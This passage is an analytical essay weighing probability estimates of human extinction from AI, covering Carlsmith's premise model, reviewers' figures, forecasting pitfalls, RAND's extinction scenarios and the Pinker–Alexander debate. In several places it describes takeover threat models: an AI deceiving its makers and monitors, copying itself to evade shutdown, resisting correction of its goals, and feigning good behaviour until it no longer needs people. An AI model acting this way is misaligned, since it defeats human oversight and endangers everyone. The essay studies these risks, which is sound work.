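Carlsmith (2022) used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. He considers systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. His estimate also includes catastrophes other than extinction, and AI systems that are less capable than a superintelligence.

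Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, asked other people to review the report and give their own estimates. The table compares his estimates with those of the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and the philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate of one in five million appeared earlier. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

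| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 30% | 77% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
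| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| **Product** | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to above 10%. He also has general doubts, because his story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", when such stories about the future are usually wrong, and because most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

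The twelve reviewers disagreed far more than that. Their totals ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Nate Soares's "at least 77%", a factor of almost four million. Seven of the twelve fell between 0.4% and 12%. Only one other reviewer went below 0.1%, an anonymous computer scientist who may have misunderstood the last premise.

Thorstad's total is so low because of two steps, the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance of disempowerment. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for each and kept his other four numbers, he would have got 0.7%, which is 32,000 times higher. In his review he wanted a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power is useful for almost anything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the leading defences of this claim and concludes that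 none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. Even if he is right about all of them, that only shows that nobody has proved the claim, and putting a step at one in a thousand requires positive evidence that it is false.

### A total with two routes

Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If it does, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. If it takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the chance that nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be flawed. Doom, which here includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, can come about through bad goals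 or through good goals that go wrong:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They then looked for probabilities that would reproduce estimates given by well-known people. They chose these probabilities as illustrations, so the figures should not be attributed to the people named.

| Matched to | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
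| Elon Musk | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |

Growiec and Prettner call the LeCun scenario "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". With p₁ at 50% and the other three probabilities at 1% each, the total is about one in 10,000. That is 200 times higher than the one in two million obtained by multiplying all four numbers, because bad goals and uncorrectable goals are alternative routes to doom, and the probabilities of the two routes are added. To get the total down to 10^-12 while leaving p₁ at 50%, each of the other three would have to be about one in a million.

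Two people can agree on p(doom) and still disagree about nearly everything that would affect it. The scenarios for Musk and Bengio, for example, have similar totals. In Musk's, AI will certainly arrive and probably take over, but will most likely treat us well. In Bengio's, every step could go either way.

### Bates's low-risk worlds

The health economist Alex Bates argued that people who multiply single best guesses overestimate the typical risk. He asked 42 readers of forums where AI risk is a common topic how likely each step was in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumed advanced AI would be invented. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the chosen answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. He borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see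 no alien civilisations.

Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, which Bates calculated from the odds, was 1.6%.

The results are lopsided because a high answer can't make up for a very low one, so the total is high only when every answer is high. Suppose the computer draws 60% four times and then 10%. The product is then 1.3%, and it stays at 1.3% even if the sixth answer is 100%.

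Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that the mean is misleading. He compares relying on the mean to a clothing shop learning that the average person has 1.97 legs and ordering its trousers accordingly. He doesn't think the risk is negligible, and says he would hesitate to donate bone marrow to a stranger if doing so carried a 1.6% chance of killing him.

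For a single decision, however, the ordinary mean is the right one to use. One reader gave the example of a bet that pays $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think both are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%, which is how often you would win if you repeated the bet with new pairs of coins like these. At 25%, the bet gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only 9%, at which you would expect to lose $11 and would turn the bet down. Grilo's median across curves had the same flaw as the geometric mean.

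The spread does matter if people can learn more before they act. Bates imagines a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Its owner then hears that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance and all others 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then either sell the house or stop worrying. In the same way, research that showed whether people could contain a hostile AI would be very valuable. Until someone has done it, the risk is the average over both possibilities, which was 9.65% in Bates's simulations.

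Even this may be too low, because Bates mixed answers from different people. Another reader imagined Aida, who gives each of six steps a 10% chance, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, hardly any of the resulting combinations match what either of them believes, and the typical total is about 0.1%, with a mean of 2.6%.

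Respondents' answers are also correlated, since someone who expects AI to be hard to align often expects it to be hard to stop. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. He accepted that his method might understate the risk by about half.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A single person's estimates can go wrong in a similar way. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's estimates then implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump later won the nomination.

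Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and thinks it combines several mistakes. People forget that each probability should assume success at every earlier stage, and even when they remember, they don't adjust their estimates enough. After winning four stages, Trump would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in 2015, but it is hard to imagine in advance how surprising those wins would be. People also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

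The last of these mistakes can greatly lower the final estimate. Someone who never assigns any step a probability above 80% will get at most 26% from six steps, 1.2% from twenty and about one in 650,000 from sixty, even if every step is practically certain.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates for cryonics Yudkowsky used as an especially bad example, objected that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of the method's use before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in a forecasting tournament said the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

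Kaufman's complaint about the name is fair. One failed forecast can't show that a method is unreliable, and an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens. Breaking a question into steps also exposes assumptions that a single guess would hide. But some evidence suggests that multiplying the steps can produce low totals. When 21 superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report, their median probabilities for the six steps multiplied to 0.2%, while their median probability for all six being true was 1%. Part of this gap may come from using medians, since the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

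Carlsmith tried to check for the problem by reducing his six premises to three. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he already knew the earlier result and was trying to be consistent with it.

Avoiding extreme probabilities can also make the final product too high. If the right probability for a step is one in a billion, a person who never goes below 1% will overstate it by a factor of ten million. So the fallacy explains how multiplying a series of likely steps can give a misleadingly small product, but it doesn't count against a sceptic who has strong evidence that one step is almost impossible.

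### Other routes to the same end

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route to disaster leaves out every other route. Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound for this reason. People might, for example, release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to use, or build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he excludes disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, although his six numbers multiply to 44%.

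If there are n independent routes to catastrophe, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For six routes at 5% each, that chance is about 26%. Soares thinks the argument should instead start by listing what has to go right for humanity to survive.

A sceptic can reply that listing routes to catastrophe inflates the total probability as easily as listing required steps shrinks it. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance of catastrophe, but if the true figure for each is 0.1%, the total is about 2%. People who are reluctant to give estimates as low as 0.1% will overestimate the total for any long list. The routes may also share a cause, such as a failure to control the goals of AI systems, and treating them as independent then counts the same danger several times. In practice, people often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong without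 estimating the probability of any of them.

This is a good reply to anyone who gets a high probability by adding up scenarios. It gives less support to a sceptic who claims the probability is astronomically low, because the total can't be smaller than the probability of the most likely route to extinction. The sceptic would have to show that every route is extremely unlikely, including those nobody has thought of.

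### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would save humanity instead of what would destroy it. They describe four barriers:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

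Humanity survives if at least one barrier holds. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Destruction here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and the period considered is the next few thousand years.

If each of the four barriers has a 90% chance of holding, even after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is one in 10,000. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 10% it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think all four barriers face serious difficulties, so they reject the 90% estimate as too optimistic and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that if there is a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that good goals or oversight will save us.

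The mathematics is the same as before, with the failure of each barrier as a step. It also doesn't establish the paper's 5% figure. Someone who gives each barrier a 75% chance of holding gets 0.4%, and 75% is not extreme confidence. The list of barriers could also be longer. The paper mentions hostile AI systems that keep one another in check, for instance, and every extra barrier lowers the overall probability. For extinction in particular, a sceptic could add the chance that a hostile AI would leave some people alive.

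An astronomically low estimate requires much more confidence than that. If the chance of destruction is T and all four barriers are equally reliable, each must have a T^(1/4) chance of failing. With two barriers, each must have a T^(1/2) chance of failing.

| Chance of destruction | Required confidence that at least one barrier holds | Each of four barriers | Each of two barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
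| 1% | 99% | 68% | 90% |
| 10^-6 | 99.9999% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| 10^-12 | 99.9999999999% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

Each figure in the third column assumes that the earlier barriers have already failed, which makes 99.9% confidence harder to justify here than for many other things people are that sure of. To reach 10^-12, the sceptic must be 99.9% sure that people could detect and disable an extremely powerful AI even if the scientific obstacles had given way, nobody had managed to ban the research, and attempts to give the AI safe goals had failed, all of which the sceptic had confidently predicted would not happen.

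The barriers could also fail together. A system that was very good at deceiving people might convince its makers that its goals were safe and then fool the people monitoring it. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that something will defeat all four barriers at once, the total chance of extinction is at least one in 10,000, however reliable each barrier looks by itself.

Most sceptics are confident in only one of the barriers. Someone who is 99% sure that nobody will ever build a superintelligence lowers their estimate of the risk by a factor of 100. To reach 10^-12, they would also have to believe that, if one were built, the chance of human extinction would be no more than one in ten billion.

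## Reasons why superintelligence might not arise or might not kill everyone

People who give low estimates usually argue that superintelligence is impossible or a long way off, that it would have no reason to harm anyone, that killing everyone is too hard, or that people would have time to stop it. How far each claim can lower the estimate depends on how sure one can be that it is true.

### Whether anyone can build one

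The psychologist Steven Pinker has dismissed disaster scenarios of this kind since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined because he thinks contests with an audience vote are a bad way to find the truth, and he defended his views in writing instead. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker wrote a far longer reply in November.

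One of Pinker's arguments is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He thinks people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to machines, and ends in omniscience.

Alexander replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will overtake people. He agrees that progress will level off eventually, but he knows of no good argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

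Alexander also reviews Pinker's record on AI progress. By Alexander's account, Pinker began doubting further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 both men took part in a discussion of why GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at sums like adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to succeed, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. A year later Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

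On whether intelligence is one thing or many, Alexander points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. The pattern seems to hold for AI too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

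The pattern in AI is weaker evidence than the pattern in animals. Each generation of models has had more data and computing power than the last, so all its skills would have improved together even if they had nothing else in common. Pinker may well be right that intelligence is a bundle of mechanisms, but a system with a thousand separate abilities, each far better than the best person's, would still be a superintelligence by the usual definition, which does not require omniscience.

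His point about knowledge is harder to answer. A model can prove theorems by computation alone, but it can't work out how a new drug will affect the liver that way. Anything that depends on biology, engineering or the behaviour of crowds would need data, and some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is. This could make a superintelligence much slower and more prone to mistakes than it is in many stories. But the need for data doesn't explain why AI should stop at the human level, because human scientists need data too.

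The evidence on how fast AI is improving is mixed, but much less favourable to sceptics than it was. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

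If that rate held, it would take a little under two years for models to manage tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is 74 times the length of the longest tasks they manage now, and the extrapolation could fail for the same reasons as a curve fitted to war deaths.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found less impressive performance in the same month. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

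The scores from Epoch's test give Pinker some support. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. If intelligence were a single quantity and the benchmarks measured it well, the two models should have done about equally well on real work too. Models seem to have improved much faster at problems with checkable answers than at deciding what matters in an open-ended problem, but METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

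According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that today's models can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, the models would need to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. METR's results are mainly about long-term planning without help.

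A sceptic could reasonably think that good judgement on open-ended problems will need a method nobody has found. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (July 2025) reported that many researchers had said something like this that year, and it found "no signs of the exponential improvements" seen in 2022 and 2023. The doubt about methods may still prove right, but the claim about progress now looks wrong. At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that can match the researchers at a leading lab to arrive in 2027, according to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026).

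Someone who gives a lot of weight to Epoch's results might be 90% sure that nobody will build a superintelligence within ten years, which would cut their estimate of the extinction risk from superintelligence in that decade by a factor of ten. Being 99.9% sure is hard to justify, because confident doubts about near-term AI progress have proved wrong several times since 2019. If superintelligence is sixty years away, people alive now have less to fear, but the chance that it eventually kills everyone may be the same.

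### Whether it would have a motive

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker accused those who fear AI of confusing intelligence with motivation. Intelligence, he argued, is the ability to find means to an end, and it doesn't supply the end. People want power because they descend from animals that competed for mates and food. Engineers design AI systems, so he saw no reason a very intelligent one would want to dominate anyone.

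The distinction between intelligence and motivation is sound, and most existential-risk researchers accept it. But it removes one reason to expect superintelligence to be safe, as well as one reason to fear it. Melanie Mitchell has said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. If Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't come with goals, it doesn't come with kindness either, and a system will be kind only if its makers succeed in making it kind.

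The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They say an AI would need general intelligence to outdo people at everything, and in humans that includes thinking about whether one's goals are worth having. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for the narrower skill of achieving goals. This is a reasonable criticism of how people state the argument, but it is a reason to expect less danger only if a machine that examined its goals would tend to replace bad ones with good ones, and people who reflect on their values don't reliably do that.

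The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on a simpler objection. In a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and that it wasn't clear that AI had any. By October 2026 he saw his old arguments as "layer-1" objections, the ones people think of first and that already have well-known replies.

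In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that he had avoided reading about the subject, partly because he was afraid of what he would have to do if he became convinced. Then the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research for AI safety and asked Gowers to advise a new institute. This prompted Gowers to read the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he finished in a day and found better than he had expected. He still says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. His change of mind is some evidence that clever people can dismiss the danger without having studied it, though reading one persuasive book can also make someone too worried.

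The usual reply to the objection that machines don't want anything is that an AI can pursue a goal without having wants as people do. A chess program presumably feels nothing about its queen, but it protects the queen because losing it makes winning harder. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains how a superintelligence could similarly protect whatever helps it reach its goal. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food. Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has more resources and prevents others from changing its goal. So if people gave an AI the wrong goal and then tried to correct it, the AI would have a reason to resist.

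Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence are also a reason to think superintelligence might not kill everyone. Survival is useful for most goals, but that doesn't show that a real system will fight for it, just as the usefulness of money doesn't show that everyone will rob a bank. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts looked for similar gaps in the argument that AI poses an existential risk.

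Grace argues that companies have good reason to build systems that get things done, but those systems may not be planners that sacrifice everything to one outcome. A system could follow a large set of habits that look purposeful in ordinary conditions but serve no consistent goal in unfamiliar ones. Even a real planner might have only short-term goals. If its goal is to finish today's accounts, conquering the world would take too long to help.

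She also doubts that an AI's values would have to match ours exactly for things to go well. Programs have learned to draw human faces from examples, without anyone writing down what a face is, and the faces they draw rarely lack a nose. Perhaps they could learn human values about as well. She thinks the standard argument may also prove too much, because companies are already more capable than any one person and pursue goals that differ from the public's, yet they haven't destroyed humanity.

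The comparison with faces is encouraging but loose. A program that draws typical faces stays near its examples, while a superintelligence that pursued a goal as far as it could would end up in situations unlike anything in its training, where a small error in what it had learned might matter a great deal. Companies differ from a superintelligence because they consist of people, who need air and food and can refuse to do things. The argument about short-term goals gets weaker as developers build systems for longer tasks, which METR's results suggest they are doing quite successfully.

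Still, Grace's objections together make it plausible that the average powerful AI would never try to seize power. But many companies and governments may build such systems, so it isn't enough for the average one to be safe. Suppose a hundred systems each have an independent one in a thousand chance of having dangerous aims. The chance that at least one does is 9.5%. The chance of disaster could be lower, because the other 99 might help people stop it, but an estimate of one in a million for the whole group would require each system to be safe with a probability of about 99.999999%. Nobody understands the training of AI systems well enough to be that sure. A person who found Grace convincing might cut their estimate by a factor of ten, or perhaps a little more.

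### Whether killing everyone is too hard

Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. With an engineer and a mathematician, he tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought it might be true because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a global catastrophe or a societal collapse as extinction.

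The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American summarises the results. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, he thinks some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. There aren't enough warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland.

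The researchers considered a pandemic a plausible threat. They thought someone could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone infected, but that communities would isolate themselves and an AI would have to reach them some other way. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people to leave only 5,000.

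People could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though its authors were unsure what part an AI would play.

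In all three scenarios, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died, because it would still have to kill the last survivors. Vermeer concludes that none of this could happen by accident and that all of it would be immensely hard. He adds that developers might still create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and that "it is not absurd" to think AI could one day kill us all.

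RAND's findings therefore don't support a tiny probability of extinction, and the team didn't offer one. The team also identified two ways that its separate scenarios might understate the danger. An attacker could combine several methods, so that no single one had to reach everybody, and the survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about such dangers, raised a more basic objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason why a superintelligence should limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also thought Vermeer was asking the wrong question, because conquerors rarely need to kill all their subjects. Nine million Dutch surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control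 in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and at any pace it liked.

A reader complained that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only the means of killing everyone. But control does make the killing much easier. An AI that ruled the world could take its time finding isolated communities, or have people build what it needed under some pretext. The Dutch example is flawed because nearly all the Dutch survived the occupation. Once an AI is in control, whether everyone dies depends mostly on what it wants, so the objection shifts the argument from physical difficulty back to motive. It also describes a permanent loss of control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody else died.

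*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. It sorts such events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who did, instead of by method. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman is the mathematician who recruited Gowers.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in their example | How it ends |
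|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy and politics, and farming stops being profitable | Most of the remaining people starve |
| States | Automated defences turn small border incidents into a world war | Almost everyone dies |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one releases diseases | Most people die |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack in simulated worlds | Most or all people die |
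| AI itself | AI systems win a war, then build an economy that doesn't need people | The AI systems use the survivors as raw material |

The rows cover both answers to the first question and every kind of culprit, so every possible case fits at least one row, but this doesn't make any row likely. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they don't estimate probabilities. Some of the stories' dates already look too early, such as 2027 for when humanoid robots start to become commonplace.

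The classification shows how much each sceptical claim leaves out. Only the last row requires an AI that wants to kill, so Pinker's point about motives has little bearing on the other four. The first row also conflicts with Vermeer's conclusion that extinction couldn't happen by accident. He reached it by studying three ways of killing people quickly, which didn't include a slow loss of farmland to machines.

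Vermeer's doubts hold up better for the states and institutions in the table. Those examples end with most or almost all people dead, and his team found it hard to see how an attacker could kill the rest. A war or terrorist attack tends to destroy the attackers' ability to continue, and may leave nobody able to hunt for people on remote islands. The physical difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a strong reason to think that human attackers with AI tools would not cause extinction.

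This reason is weaker if an AI wins and stays in power. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, an AI releases biological weapons and then uses drones to kill the survivors. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens by quoting this passage as an example of what Pinker finds hard to believe. The scenario is probably wrong in most of its details, but it does deal with the isolated communities that RAND considered the main obstacle, which requires assuming a large robot industry.

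A sceptic might reasonably put the chance that a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone after taking over at only one in ten, because it might not bother to pursue the last few thousand people, or might keep some alive. A chance of one in a thousand would be much harder to defend, because it would mean that such an AI almost always left survivors who could rebuild, even with centuries to kill them and factories spreading across their land.

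### Whether people could stop it in time

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker's advice about a malevolent and all-powerful computer was "Don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues combine remarks like these into what they call the checkpoints argument, which holds that people could choose differently at each step towards extinction. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, they would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to dangerous weapons, and fail to switch it off.

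Pinker's advice is good, but anyone who gives a low estimate of extinction risk on that basis has to predict that people will follow it. Musk, for example, is building AI despite his own estimate of the danger.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are weak. It could make money on financial markets, write messages that win people over, and break into computer systems. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would do great harm. Schmidt himself had become more worried by 2023, though more about people misusing AI than about a superintelligence.

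This reply does too little to show that great intelligence would bring great power. A prisoner far cleverer than the guards may still be unable to escape a locked cell. Systems are also likely to pass through a stage at which they are capable enough to attempt an escape but not to succeed. A clumsy attempt would warn people, and they could study the system that made it.

An AI that understood how much it depended on people might not try to kill them. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres as we depend on plants for oxygen. According to Robbins (2026), in a satirical commentary on the exchange titled *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker makes a similar point in his November reply. He regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and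 electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves.

AI currently depends on people to maintain it, and RAND's requirement that an AI be able to run without human maintainers reflects this. But this dependence protects people only until robots can run the mines, factories and power stations. An AI with hostile aims would have a strong reason to behave well until then, so its good behaviour would tell us little about its aims. The AI in *AI 2027* waits in this way until people believe they have solved the problem of controlling it.

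Nobody could automate the world's economy in secret, and doing so would probably take years. Of all the checkpoints after superintelligence arrives, this is the easiest for people to recognise. But each step would be profitable and look harmless by itself. In Critch and Tsimerman's first story, everyone can see the robots taking over, and many people welcome them because the economy is growing and the robots are pleasant company.

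Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint, the decision to build a superintelligence at all, more promising. Stopping there would still require people to recognise that a system is dangerous before they finish it, and then agree not to finish it. Developers understand little of how AI models work inside, and new abilities have often surprised them. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, but no leading lab joined.

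That refusal is only modest evidence about the future. Few people thought the models of 2023 were close to being able to kill anyone, and governments that ignored warnings have often acted after an accident. A frightening but limited incident might well lead to a ban. The checkpoints argument works only if such an incident comes early enough and every country that could build a superintelligence responds.

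Another argument in the same paper concerns what Swoboda and colleagues call human frailty, meaning our ordinary failings of knowledge, judgement and character. Its premise is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with such failings, for example when a designer is careless, a user is malicious or a regulator is captured by industry. Reducing these failings would therefore reduce the danger, and there are plenty of other reasons to reduce them. Its conclusion is that hardly anyone needs to spend money studying AI takeovers.

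This conclusion is about spending and doesn't depend on the risk being low, so someone could accept the whole argument and still put the risk at 30%. If the argument is sound, it shows that special research on superintelligence is unnecessary, but not that superintelligence is safe.

Swoboda and colleagues object that several groups of scientists might each do careful work whose results become dangerous only when someone combines them. A defender of the argument can reply that the failure to foresee the combination was itself due to human frailty. But then every harm from any technology is due to human frailty, and the advice to reduce that frailty is too vague to follow. Making the advice specific would require finding out which mistakes could lead to a takeover, which is the research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

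They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, particularly if humanity gets only one chance. Eminent experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which makes it harder to be confident that everyone will recognise the danger when it comes.

The chance to intervene probably deserves more weight than Swoboda and colleagues give it, because several of the checkpoints would be visible and people don't want to die. One could reasonably put the chance that governments and companies would stop a dangerous system at 90%. Putting it at 99.9% would call for a comparable precedent, such as their having halted a profitable technology worldwide before it killed anyone, while rival countries were racing to develop it.

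## Whether societal collapse is the greater danger

Many people who dismiss extinction by AI still expect societies to collapse, and they think superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. Societies have collapsed many times, and historians can study how it happened. Nuclear weapons, a warming climate and dangerous diseases already exist, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence and no AI has ever wiped out a species. They conclude that someone with limited time and money should work on preventing collapse.

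Most of these facts are right, but recorded collapses were much smaller than the one people now fear, and the more likely of two dangers isn't necessarily the greater one.

### The record of past collapses

Luke Kemp studies societal collapse at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he counts the fall of a government, or of an economy as in the 1930s, as a societal collapse only if the rest of society breaks down with it.

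The average state in history lasted 326 years, and the average empire of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155. If the risk is the same every year, an average state has a 3% chance of ending within a decade and a 26% chance within a century, and one of today's 205 states should end roughly every year and a half. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires supports the assumption of constant risk, since an empire was as likely to end at the age of 20 as at 200.

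However, the 3% is the rate at which states end, and most of those endings would not be collapses. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states, and it counts changes of dynasty as endings, and even Rome's change from a republic to an empire. Kemp hopes to separate collapses from changes of ruler. He also left out 30 societies, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because their dates were disputed or they may not have been states.

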